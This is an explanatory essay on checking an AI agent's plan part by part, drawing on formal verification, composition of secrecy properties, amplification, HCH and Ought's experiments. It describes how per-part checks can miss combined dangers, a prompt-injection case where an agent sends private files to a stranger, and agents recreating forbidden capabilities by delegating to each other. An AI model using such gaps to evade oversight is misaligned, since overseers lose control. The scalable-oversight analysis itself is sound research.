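Adding larger reports can make any pattern acyclic. In the extreme case, one reviewer covers every variable, which defeats the purpose of splitting. *Treewidth* measures how large the largest group of variables has to be.

To define it, draw a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that appear in the same part. Then arrange groups of variables in a tree, a branching pattern without loops, so that:

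- every variable belongs to at least one group;
- the two ends of every line appear together in some group;
- the groups that contain any given variable are connected to one another in the tree.

The width of this arrangement is the size of its largest group minus 1, and the treewidth is the smallest width that any arrangement achieves. Variables with no lines between them have treewidth 0, and a chain has treewidth 1. A ring of any length has treewidth 2. If all *n* variables are linked to each other, the treewidth is *n* − 1 and the variables cannot be split into smaller groups.

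In a ring of four variables, A, B, C and D, the groups {A, B, C} and {A, C, D} satisfy the definition. If each variable has two settings, A and C have four combinations of settings. The reviewer of the first group reports the best value B can achieve for each combination. The reviewer of the second group adds the best value D can achieve for each, and the highest total gives the best plan. The hospital's reviewers similarly gave one figure for a failure with the engineer present and another for a failure with the engineer absent.

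The reduction in work grows quickly with the number of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables have 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. If they form a ring, 28 groups of three are enough. Each group has eight combinations, so the reviewers examine only 224. In general, the work grows in proportion to the number of groups but exponentially with their size. Finding the exact treewidth is NP-hard, but for any fixed limit, a computer can check in linear time whether the treewidth is within it.

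Treewidth depends only on which variables are linked, not on how strongly, so a harmless link counts as much as a dangerous one. Unnoticed links aren't counted, so a low treewidth is reassuring only if the list of links is complete.

A variable that every part uses, such as whether the main power is on, adds at most 1 to the treewidth, because we can include it in every group. A limit on a total, such as the number of minutes a service may be down, is harder because it links every part to every other. The reviewers can handle such a limit by working in order and passing along a running total. Each reviewer must then consider every total that the earlier parts could have produced, which is manageable for whole minutes up to an hour but not for a quantity with millions of possible values.

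## Which safety requirements can be checked part by part

Some requirements on a plan are pass-or-fail, so there are no scores to add up. For example, the hospital's records must survive the move, the new logins must eventually work, and outsiders must not learn who the patients are. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied when separate proofs about the parts of a program amount to a proof about the whole, and the answer depends partly on the kind of requirement.

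These results hold for any system that we can describe as a sequence of states, so they apply directly to an AI agent's plan. We can still draw wrong conclusions from them if the description leaves something out.

### Runs and kinds of requirement

A *run* is an infinite sequence of states *s*₀*s*₁*s*₂… in which each state after the first results from one action in the previous state. If the work ends, the last state repeats forever. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its possible runs are in the set.

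A *safety property* forbids some bad event. An example is "the agent never deletes the only good copy of the records". If a run violates the property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair the violation. Formally, *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside *P* for every continuation β.

A *liveness property* requires something to happen eventually, such as "the new logins eventually work". Formally, *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that αβ is in *P*. However long the staff have waited, the logins might still start working tomorrow, so no finite log is enough to prove a violation. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property, because if the logins still don't work when the deadline passes, the log up to that point is enough to prove a violation.

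These technical terms don't match the everyday meaning of safety. An agent that does nothing never deletes a record, but patients could be harmed if their allergy lists never reappear.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "the program stops with the right answer" combines "it never stops with a wrong answer" and "it eventually stops". A combination of safety properties is always another safety property, but liveness properties can conflict. "From some point on, staff use only the old system" and "from some point on, staff use only the new system" can each still be met whatever has happened so far, but no run meets both. Showing that each goal is still achievable therefore doesn't show that they are achievable together.

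Other requirements concern several runs at once. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses the term "hyperproperties" for requirements on the whole set of runs that a system allows. One example is a limit on the average response time over all runs, since a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast. Another is secrecy, because whether a public screen reveals a secret depends on what the screen could have shown if the secret had been different. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) adds robustness, which compares how a system behaves on slightly different inputs.

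If a plan leaves some choices open and every permitted run meets a safety property, an overseer can let the agent settle those choices however it likes. With secrecy, settling the choices can break the requirement. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its output reveals nothing, because both values are possible whatever the secret is. But if we remove the first two options, the system always outputs the secret.

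### Invariants

The usual way to prove a safety property is to find an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that no step can make false. Writing *I*′ for the condition *I* after a step, the rule is:

if the starting state satisfies *I*, and *I* together with any step implies *I*′, then *I* is always true.

In *Composition*, Lamport (1998) uses a clock to explain why proofs need invariants. The clock's next hour is (*hour* mod 12) + 1, and we want to prove that it goes from 12 to 1 and otherwise adds 1. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this, since a clock showing 25 would go to 2 instead of 26. The proof works once we add the invariant that the hour is between 1 and 12, which is true at the start and stays true after every step.

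Invariants are well suited to checking a plan part by part. If every step in every part preserves the same invariant, the whole plan preserves it, whatever order the steps come in. Each reviewer needs to know the invariant but not the other parts.

For the hospital, the invariant could be "at least one complete, tested copy of the records exists". The reviewer of the deletion then has to consider every state that satisfies the invariant, including one in which the old store holds the only good copy. Deleting the store in that state would break the invariant, so the reviewer can't approve the step as it stands. The reviewer could approve "delete the old store only if the new store holds a complete, tested copy", provided nothing can happen between the test and the deletion. The reviewer of the backups would have to add a similar condition. This prevents the failure described earlier, in which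 three reviewers each relied on protection that the other two parts removed.

Someone still has to find the invariant, which Lamport considers one of the hard parts of a proof. In the hospital's case, that person has to understand what the six parts could together do to the records, even if the reviewers don't need to.

### Parts that leave each other alone

A proof about one part often relies on conditions more specific than a shared invariant. Susan Owicki and David Gries published a method for such proofs in 1976. The analyst writes a condition before every step of every part and proves that each step makes the next condition in its own part true. The analyst must also prove *interference freedom*, which means that no step makes a condition in another part false.

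With six parts of ten steps each, there are 60 steps to check within the parts. Each step could also disturb any of the 50 conditions in the other parts, which adds 3,000 checks for interference. The method divides the proof into small pieces, but most of them concern how the parts affect each other.

*Separation logic*, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, avoids most of these checks by keeping track of which memory each part uses. In this logic, {*P*} *C* {*Q*} means that if *P* is true beforehand, the program *C* can run using only the memory that *P* describes and any new memory it is given, and *Q* is true if *C* finishes. *P* ∗ *R* means that *P* and *R* are true of two separate areas of memory. The *frame rule* is:

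if {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, then {*P* ∗ *R*} *C* {*Q* ∗ *R*},

as long as *C* changes no variable that *R* mentions. A reviewer can prove something about *C* once, using only the memory that *C* needs, and the proof stays valid in any larger system that leaves that memory alone. The walls of safe stones between regions of a Go board make local analysis reusable in much the same way.

The rule covers only properties the logic describes. Two programs can use separate memory and still slow each other down by sharing a processor, so a proof that each produces the right data doesn't show that either will produce it on time.

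### Relying on what other parts promise

Most useful parts have to communicate, so they cannot avoid affecting each other entirely. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each part has an *interface*, a stated channel through which other parts may affect it. Each part also has a list of assumptions about the other parts and a list of guarantees it must meet if those assumptions hold.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) describes two processes that find the greatest common divisor of *a* and *b* by repeated subtraction. One replaces *a* with *a* − *b* whenever *a* is larger, and the other replaces *b* with *b* − *a* whenever *b* is larger. Suppose the first process reads *b* and subtracts it a moment later. If *b* could change in between, the process might subtract an out-of-date number. The first process therefore relies on *b* staying the same while *a* is larger, and the second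 guarantees this by acting only when *b* is larger. To check the first process, a reviewer needs to know only this guarantee about the second.

For two parts with assumptions *A*₁ and *A*₂ and guarantees *G*₁ and *G*₂, a simple version of the rule has four premises:

1. Part 1 satisfies *G*₁ at the start, and if *A*₁ has been true up to time *n*, part 1 satisfies *G*₁ up to time *n* + 1.
2. Part 2 does the same with *A*₂ and *G*₂.
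3. As long as *G*₁ and *G*₂ are both true, so are *A*₁ and *A*₂.
4. All four are safety properties, and the two parts never change their outputs in the same step.

It follows by induction that *G*₁ and *G*₂ are always true. Both are true at the start. If both have been true up to time *n*, then the assumptions have been too, so both guarantees hold for one more step.

The first two premises need the extra step. Without it, we could choose assumptions and guarantees that are impossible to satisfy. Because the assumptions could never be true, each part would trivially meet its guarantee whenever its assumption held, and the rule would let us derive the impossible guarantees.

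The rule is circular because each part relies on the other. Abadi and Lamport use two processes to show when this is acceptable. One keeps copying *d* into *c*, and the other keeps copying *c* into *d*. Both variables start at 0. The first process guarantees that *c* is always 0 if *d* is always 0, and the second guarantees that *d* is always 0 if *c* is. Together they keep both variables at 0.

The result changes with "eventually 1" in place of "always 0". If *d* eventually becomes 1, the first process will copy it into *c*, and the second will copy a 1 from *c* into *d*. Each process meets its specification, yet both variables stay at 0 forever. Two parts can safely guarantee that neither will fail before the other does. But if each guarantees that it will act once the other has acted, both may wait forever, as the hospital's login switch and database restart may do when each waits for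 the other to finish.

A proof that something eventually happens must not be circular. Typically, the analyst finds a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of records still to copy. At least one part must be able to make progress without waiting for the others.

### Lamport's objection

Lamport helped prove the assume-guarantee theorem but thinks that dividing a proof this way usually makes it harder. In a note about *Composition*, he calls the approach "rather silly". He argues that, even in the best case, a proof about separate components contains the same steps as a direct proof, in a different order. The analyst also has to invent the assumptions and show that the components satisfy them.

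Lamport's rule of thumb is that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the system's description. He compares an algorithm that takes 50 lines to describe with a computer protocol that takes 1,900, and expects the protocol's proof to be about 1,500 times longer. Under this rule, dividing a system into ten independent components of equal size would cut the total work to a tenth, because each proof would be a hundredth as long. But when components communicate, the invariant for one generally has to include variables that belong to another, so this reduction is no longer guaranteed.

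He makes two exceptions. Dividing the proof is worthwhile if the components become small enough for a computer to check every case. He and Robert Kurshan did this with a circuit that multiplies 64-bit numbers. Dividing the proof is also unavoidable for a component that people will reuse in systems that don't exist yet.

Overseers are often in a position like the first exception. If people can judge the parts of a plan but nobody can judge the whole, splitting it may be worth the extra work. Abadi and Lamport add that splitting helps only if each component works under a simple assumption about the others. Splitting the plan achieves little if a reviewer of the hospital's copying needs a full description of the other five parts.

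Lamport accepts breaking a proof into steps, as all mathematicians do, but objects to assuming that the steps should follow the boundaries between components. An overseer could likewise split the argument that the records are safe by time, with one reviewer considering everything the agent might do before the new copy passes its test and another considering everything it might do afterwards.

### How secure parts can reveal a secret

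*Noninterference* is a strict form of secrecy in which nothing that users with access to secrets do can affect what other users see. For systems that make random choices, researchers also use a version that requires, for any two possible runs, a third with the secret inputs of one and the public inputs and outputs of the other. Whatever the public sees is then compatible with every possible secret input.

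McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, drew attention to the problem that systems which satisfy such a requirement separately may not satisfy it when someone connects them. We can see this with two invented machines:

1. Machine A receives a secret bit *h*.
2. A picks a random bit *k* and sends it privately to machine B. At the same moment, B picks a random bit *j* and sends it privately to A.
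3. A publishes 1 if an odd number of the bits *h*, *j* and *k* are 1, and 0 otherwise.
4. B does the same with *j* and *k*.

On its own, machine A reveals nothing about its secret inputs, *h* and *j*, because the random choice of *k* makes either public result possible. Machine B reveals nothing about its secret input, *k*, because *j* is chosen at random. But the two public results differ exactly when *h* is 1. For example, if *h* and *j* are 1 and *k* is 0, A publishes 0 and B publishes 1. Two reviewers could each correctly approve one machine, and anyone who saw both results would still learn *h*.

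The leak depends on private messages going in both directions. If B kept *j* to itself and A used only *h* and *k*, comparing the two results would reveal nothing about *h*, because *j* would hide it. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference still holds when systems are connected without such feedback. They also gave a way of connecting systems that preserves noninterference even with feedback.

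The assume-guarantee rule doesn't help here because it applies to properties of single runs, whereas these forms of secrecy depend on which other runs are possible (McLean, 1994, *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*).

One remedy is to hold each part to a requirement that still holds when the parts are connected. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness. McLean proposes a simpler one, separability, under which any secret behaviour the system permits can occur alongside any public behaviour it permits. Machine A does not meet this requirement, because *h*, *j* and *k* together determine what it publishes. Separability still holds when the connections include feedback, but it also prevents secret activity from depending on public activity. For example, a hospital system that met it could not let a public appointment request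 change a confidential patient record.

The problem also affects widely used software. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, by Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, shows that two systems can become insecure when they run in parallel, even if each satisfies a weaker form of noninterference that tools such as JSFlow and Jif enforce.

Comparing runs of the whole system is sometimes easier than dividing it into parts. For example, if the public results must be the same whenever the public inputs are the same, two runs are enough to show any violation, so the analyst can treat two copies of the system as one larger system and look for an invariant that covers both. Clarkson and Schneider extend this method to any requirement whose violations show up in a fixed number of runs.

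### Two harmless agents and a forbidden capability

Safety properties can also fail when parts are combined, if the checks on each part don't cover the combination. The smallest example has three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, of which *f* is forbidden. Its only rule is that anyone who has both *u*₁ and *u*₂ can obtain *f*.

1. One agent has *u*₁. The rule also requires *u*₂, so the agent can't obtain anything else and passes its check.
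2. Another agent has *u*₂. It lacks *u*₁, so it passes too.
3. If the agents work together, they have both *u*₁ and *u*₂, and can obtain *f*.

To find everything a group can do, we start with its members' capabilities, add whatever the rules allow, and repeat until nothing changes. This takes little computation, because every round except the last adds at least one capability. Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski analysed this kind of reasoning in 1976, for rules of the form "if all of these are true, so is that".

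Separate checks can miss a danger only if some rule has more than one condition. If every rule had a single condition, we could trace any capability the group obtains back to one starting capability. The agent with that capability could have obtained the result alone, so its own check would have revealed the danger.

Steps that need several capabilities at once are common in tests of AI agents. They appear in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from ToolBench and TaskBench, two public collections of tasks that use software tools. An automatic rule identified these steps in the ToolBench runs and may have misclassified some. The figure doesn't measure how often harm occurs, since most combinations of tools are harmless.

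The value of an extra capability can rise as a group gains others. Adding *u*₂ to a group with no capabilities gives it one, but adding *u*₂ to a group that already has *u*₁ gives it two more, *u*₂ and *f*. The interaction test for additive value gives 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1 instead of 0. An overseer therefore can't assume diminishing returns. The overseer also can't search for dangerous groups by adding whichever capability seems to matter most at each stage, because *u*₁ and *u*₂ both look unimportant until the group has both.

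An overseer could instead list the smallest dangerous combinations and reject any group that contains one, but the list may be very long. If reaching *f* requires opening ten locks, and each lock has its own two tools, either of which opens it, the list has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Running the procedure above on each proposed group is simpler, but it works only if the overseer knows all the rules.

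Some harms require several capabilities at once. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, suggest guarding against such harms by dividing the capabilities among agents. For example, an agent that can read private files, browse the web and send messages might follow an instruction hidden on a web page and send the files to a stranger. Hyland and colleagues would give these abilities to three separate agents and check what passes between them. They warn that the agents could recreate the dangerous combination by delegating work to one another, and that the proposal still needs theorems about when safe components make a safe system.

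*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes formal rules for combining safety claims about AI components, such as robustness scores, into an argument about the whole system. In a case study, a prototype automatically blocked deployments that broke a predefined policy. This shows that software can enforce such a policy, but not that every system meeting the policy is safe. Measuring robustness requires comparing several runs, so a rule that works for safety properties may not work for robustness scores. For example, two components that each at most double a disturbance may quadruple it when one feeds into the other.

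### Leveson's argument that safety belongs to the system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, argues in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is a property of a whole system, including its surroundings and the people who run it. We can ask whether a valve opens when it should, but whether opening it is safe depends on what else is happening in the plant. Parts can be perfectly reliable, each doing what its specification requires, and still cause an accident together.

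One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in December 1999. Investigators had no data from the final descent but settled on a most probable cause. When the lander's legs unfolded, they jolted the sensors meant to detect the ground. The software treated the brief signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Leveson points out that such signals were a normal effect of unfolding the legs and that the software handled them as specified, so neither the legs nor the software had failed. The designers had not accounted for how the two would affect each other.

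In assume-guarantee terms, the software assumed that the sensors would signal only on landing, but nothing about the legs guaranteed this. Checking whether the guarantees implied the assumptions would have exposed the gap, but only if someone had written that assumption down and known what the legs did to the sensors. The check covers only stated assumptions and guarantees, so it can't find an assumption that nobody noticed they were making.

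Leveson therefore starts with the accidents the whole system must avoid and works out what each part, and each exchange between parts, must do to prevent them. Engineers can still test many of these requirements separately. At the hospital, an overseer would first ask how patients could be harmed during the move and then give the six reviewers their questions, instead of asking each reviewer whether their part looks safe.

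## Amplification: splitting a question among many limited judges

Someone has to decide what to ask each of the hospital's reviewers. In amplification, a scheme from 2018, a person answers a hard question with help from copies of an AI system. Choosing what to ask each copy is part of the method, and the system eventually learns to do that too.

### One round of amplification

Christiano and colleagues call the person *H* and the AI system *X*. Given a question *Q*, *H* asks a subquestion *Q*₁, reads *X*'s answer *A*₁, chooses the next subquestion in the light of it, and continues for a fixed number of steps *k*. *H* then writes the final answer *A*. The record of the round is

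(*Q*, *Q*₁, *A*₁, …, *Q*ₖ, *A*ₖ, *A*).

A second system, *H*′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions *H* would ask and how *H* would use the replies. *H*′ can then stand in for *H* on far more questions than a person has time for, and *X* learns to reach in one step the answers that *H*′ and *X* reach together. At first *X* answers at random, so it can learn to answer only the questions *H* can answer alone. Once *X* can answer those, *H* can use it to answer slightly harder questions, which *X* learns to answer next.

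Christiano and colleagues tried this on five computational puzzles, with a short program in place of the person. In one puzzle, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the question is where item *x* ends up after, say, 13 applications. The program sends *X* a subquestion about where *x* ends up after 6 applications, then another about where that item ends up after 6 more, and looks up the last step itself. Neither subquestion mentions 13, so *X* can answer each without being given the original question. But the second subquestion depends on the answer to the first, so if that answer is wrong, a correct answer to the second is useless.

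In *X*, the system trained by amplification learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. The splitting program supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 examples per puzzle, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is good evidence that the training loop works when someone already has a correct way to split the task. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether people can split real questions.

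### A tree of people

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes the ideal that amplification tries to approximate. In it, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. He is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. This ideal is called HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, nobody does any work. The tree produces an answer if each subquestion is smaller, in some well-defined sense, than the question it came from, so that eventually somebody can answer unaided. Without such an ordering, more than one pattern of answers can fit the definition. A commenter gave the example of an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it, in which case every copy would still be imitating Hugh perfectly. Christiano agreed that someone would have to rule out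 bad solutions like this and could not count on the method to avoid them.

The same commenter asked what ten levels of people could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that they could get from no calculus to general relativity, provided that messages could contain pointers to other parts of the tree, but he added that most people were less optimistic. The full tree would contain about 1.1 billion people and use 3 million years of work. The commenter pointed out that a day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus.

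### The argument for trusting the tree

An overseer who relies on such a tree needs three premises:

1. People can keep splitting a hard question until each piece takes little time and little knowledge of the rest.
2. Each person is reliable on their own piece.
3. If the answers to the pieces are correct and well-intentioned, so is the answer that someone builds from them.

The conclusion follows by induction. The people at the bottom are right by the second premise, and each level above them is right by the third. If the first premise fails, the tree gets stuck, which is a loss of capability. If the third fails, the tree can give a harmful answer even if everyone in it does a good job.

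Christiano and colleagues defend a weaker form of the first premise. They argue that the split need not be efficient as long as it helps at all, because ten copies that together do 10% better than one still give *X* something to learn from. This is a reasonable defence of amplification as a training method, but it doesn't help an overseer much, since a panel that does 10% better than one reviewer may still approve a dangerous plan.

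### What counts as a subproblem

Solving a subproblem seems different from thinking about a problem for an hour, though both teach you something new. Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, proposes that the difference is the length of the result. A chess player who works out whether a bishop move is any good can report "that move is terrible" without listing the lines she examined. She couldn't summarize an hour of general thought about the position so briefly. On this view, a good split hides complexity, much as interfaces between teams' parts of a large program let each team ignore most of the rest.

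One critic objects that a long result can be harmless if it is easy to use. Two people could each compute a long string of digits, and a third could compare the strings digit by digit without understanding either. The critic would judge a split by the total work needed to solve the problem that way. Length is still a useful warning sign when the person combining the answers has to understand them.

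Harth also gives a formal version. For a given person, each statement *s* has a difficulty *d*(*s*), which measures how hard it is for that person to verify. An *explanation* of *s* is a list of statements *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ together with one more:

"*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ together imply *s*."

Because the list includes this last statement, anyone who rejects *s* must reject something on the list. In the burner and napkins example, both steps are safe, and the false statement is that two safe steps make a safe plan. The formalism makes the interaction explicit, but the last statement may be as hard to judge as the original question.

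A good explanation can also exist without anyone finding it. Suppose *s* has a million possible explanations, only one of which is easy to verify, and a person has time to try 100 at random. The person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, although anyone who saw it could check it at once. For example, the standard proof that there are infinitely many primes shows how to construct a new prime from any finite set of them. Many people who could follow that proof would never think to ask whether such a construction exists. People in an HCH tree have to find the split themselves, so Harth expects them to do worse than people who check an explanation that a capable system has already found.

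His main doubt about HCH concerns how often a person can alternate between asking and learning. Suppose each answer increases your understanding by a fraction *c* of what it was before. After *t* questions, it has grown by a factor of

(1 + *c*)ᵗ.

With *c* = 0.1 and ten questions, understanding grows by a factor of about 2.6. Someone who thinks alone for years may gain only a thousandth as much from each question, but after 100,000 questions their understanding has grown by a factor of about 22,000. Asking the tree which questions to ask doesn't remove the limit, because good questions tend to come from the answers to earlier ones. People in the tree must also pass on what they learn in messages, so whatever they cannot write down is lost.

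The conclusion depends heavily on the growth rule, an assumption that Harth calls an approximation. He was still willing to bet on the conclusion, giving an 85% chance that the research group Ought would fail to get people to solve the hardest exercise in an unfamiliar textbook this way, with each person working for at most 30 minutes.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a list of the group's work on the subject, includes a programming relay that ran from September to November 2018. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who had not seen them. The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes. The 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, started 40 problems and solved four.

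The relay took an average of 72 minutes per problem, so it was probably less efficient than working alone. But the organisers did not rigorously compare the two, and players might have improved with practice. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five players.

How the relays failed is more informative than the score. The longest had 41 players and never reached the answer, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody found. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the problem and a large program within ten minutes. One participant recalled spending an entire turn reading ten pages of notes, but made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

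This fits Harth's view that a good subproblem has a short description and a short result. But the relay did not closely imitate HCH, because players worked one after another instead of in a tree, and each could see the original problem.

### Judging one step of an argument

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested the second premise more directly. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Other participants, who had not read the review, each judged single steps, such as whether the quotations supported a subclaim or whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim.

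The combination rule was a logical AND, so every step had to pass. The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with about four steps each. Across the whole experiment, participants made 2,722 judgements.

| What a step needed in order to pass | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Even the lowest judgements were above roughly 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |
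| About three quarters of judgements were above 50% | 12 of 24 | 9 of 25 |

Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance, so the arguments helped. But the judges disagreed so much that the results depended on the passing rule, and Ought chose the first rule in the table after seeing the data. A simpler version, in which one step led directly from quotations to the main claim, accepted nine true claims and two false ones. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that splitting the argument further improved the verdicts.

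Some of the mistakes were carelessness, but others came from the split itself. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to support it. The whole review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but this evidence was too spread out to fit in a short quotation. If *S* is the claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full text, Ought describes such cases as

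P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

A judge who sees only *q* and believes the claim is reasoning correctly from the evidence, so averaging more judges who also see only *q* would not help. The same limit made some true claims fail, for example when a reviewer conveyed over a whole paragraph that a film was good but never said so in a single sentence.

The arguments were also small and somewhat artificial. Ought's staff wrote them and were told to choose claims that suited this structure. The results might have been worse with harder claims, or better with clearer instructions or fuller rebuttals.

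### Summarising a book from the bottom up

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) applied the idea at a much larger scale at OpenAI in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A fixed procedure cut a book into passages, and a version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each one. The model then summarised these summaries, typically in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the book.

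The passages were not independent, since a scene late in a novel may make no sense to someone who has not read the start. Wu and colleagues therefore gave the model earlier summaries from the same level along with each new passage. People trained the model by writing summaries or choosing the better of two, working on one point in the tree at a time. The reward for a summary did not depend on how useful it was for producing the summaries above it.

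The method produced plausible summaries of books with hundreds of thousands of words, and nobody had to read a whole book to give feedback. Without the split, each example would have cost more than 50 times as much. But only about 5% of the books got a summary as good as a human one. The model often left out important details or missed the broader context. One version's summary of Barack Obama's memoir spends two of its few sentences on a woman named Laura and her cancer, without explaining why she matters to the book.

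A person can trace an odd sentence like that down the tree to the passage it came from. An omission is harder to catch, because someone who judges a high-level summary against the summaries below it cannot notice an event that those summaries left out.

These results are out of date as a measure of what models can do. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, at once, while many current models can take in a whole novel. We also can't tell from Wu and colleagues' result how much of the shortfall came from splitting the task and how much came from using a weak model.

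Language models now do much of the work that Ought gave to people. EleutherAI, a research group, had GPT-3 evaluate nested arithmetic expressions and found that it made more mistakes as the nesting got deeper. Ought published a library and tutorial for splitting tasks among language models. AI agents now divide long proofs and programming projects among themselves. Better models make the second premise easier to satisfy, at least for questions whose answers someone can check, but they do not by themselves establish the third.

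### Good parts and bad wholes

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that an AI system can lack several properties we want even when its parts have them. He understands transistors, how to build a processor from them, and how to write and train a neural network on that processor, but he doesn't understand what happens inside the trained network. Transistors also have no goals, yet if an AI agent can be built at all, it can be built from transistors.

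The same applies to being *corrigible*, or willing to accept correction from people. Wentworth imagines overseeing every logic gate while a computer runs a program. Even if he confirmed that no gate did anything suspicious, the program could still be malicious. Inspecting each gate more carefully would not help, because maliciousness isn't a property of any single gate.

He makes an exception for very capable agents. If each agent in a group is well-intentioned and can model the others and the group as a whole, each can choose actions that make the group behave well. But amplification divides a task because no single agent can understand all of it, and people in large organisations rarely understand the whole organisation either.

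Defenders of amplification can accept all of this. They need only claim that *some* ways of combining good parts give a good whole, and that we can choose one of them. Engineers do this when they build a processor or a compiler that they can understand despite its size. On this view, a large network of well-behaved parts can be safe if the interfaces between them are good and unexpected interactions are few.

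In HCH the interface is ordinary language, which Wentworth considers a poor one. He notes that people seldom disagree about what "tree" means but often fail to explain what they want, as when clients talk to sellers. Formal verification deals with this by requiring explicit assumptions and guarantees for each part, whereas a question in English usually leaves most of them out. The reply therefore answers the claim that amplification must fail, but it is still necessary to show that a particular interface is good enough.

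### Yudkowsky's objection and Christiano's answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, raised a related objection in 2018. He imagined agents that each run for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and could learn algebra by the end of the day. He asked how a large number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that requires advanced calculus. The only way he saw was for them to carry out, step by step, a program that none of them understood.

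In that case they would have no way to act on their good intentions. Yudkowsky compares them to the man in John Searle's "Chinese room", who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without knowing the language. By following the rules, the man might order a meal in perfect Chinese, but he could not use them to order what he likes.

Christiano replied that a system becomes misaligned because something in it is optimising for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat. He said he had never argued that a system of aligned parts is aligned, and he agreed that well-meaning agents could together carry out a harmful search, in which case the method would be "back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can split up thinking, and hoped to settle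 it with experiments on simple tasks.

A second objection is that checking one part may not reveal everything it does. We can easily verify that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send phone signals. Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, since it would add no hidden behaviour. An imitation that merely looks right to a human judge could still add some. Christiano thought exact imitation implausible, so he planned to have a more capable overseer examine the inner workings of each weaker agent, and to add methods for finding rare failures. He said both were hard problems, and accepted that his approach was probably doomed if either proved impossible.

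This exchange shows that the third premise needs another condition, though it doesn't prove that amplification fails. The premise must require good intentions in each part and also rule out harmful optimisation by the group. Christiano describes this second condition in his reply but doesn't give a test for it.

### The part-to-complete hypothesis

Mai and colleagues hope that training can supply some of what is missing. In their scheme, a highly capable planner splits a task into parts, an AI system with roughly human ability solves and judges each part, and the planner combines the solutions. An automatic verifier then checks whether the result is correct. The planner's reward is the verifier's score plus the sum of the scores for the parts.

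This reward does not measure whether the combined solution is aligned with what people want. If the verifier checks only that the group has a suitable table, the program that books every restaurant earns the same reward as the one that books once. The part-to-complete hypothesis is that the planner will still learn the intention behind the judgements of the parts and apply it to the whole. Mai and colleagues compare this to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels learns more than the labels contain.

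They suggest three ways to make the hypothesis more likely to hold:

- Restrict how the planner may combine parts. A ban on loops inside other loops would exclude the bad restaurant program as they wrote it, although a planner could make the same bookings from a single long list.
- Avoid making the parts too simple, because the difficult decisions then move into the combination, which nobody judges. Wentworth's logic gates are the extreme case.
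- Have the planner summarise the complete solution for the human-level system to judge. This is a check of the whole, though an imperfect one, and it depends on the summary including the extra bookings.

Mai and colleagues propose measuring the effect by giving a model feedback from non-experts on parts of risky specialist tasks, then assessing its complete solutions. No such test appears to have been published. In March 2026 the project's page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, still had the hypothesis as a central question and listed only two outputs, the original position paper and a talk.

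The nearest evidence may be the book summaries, since that model also received rewards only for separate pieces of work. After training on only the first group of passages and their combined summary, it could summarise the rest of the tree. That is a kind of generalisation from part to whole, but people had also judged examples of the combining step, and the task gave the model no reason to pursue a goal its judges would reject.

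## Debate: how sensitive the whole is to one wrong part

Debate rewards a second AI system for finding a flaw in the first system's answer, whereas amplification has no role dedicated to looking for mistakes. If the second system can find the flaw, the judge only needs to look at the part that contains it. But if it can only guess where the flaw is, the work needed to reach a reliable verdict depends on how many parts have to be wrong before the whole is wrong.

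### Following one path

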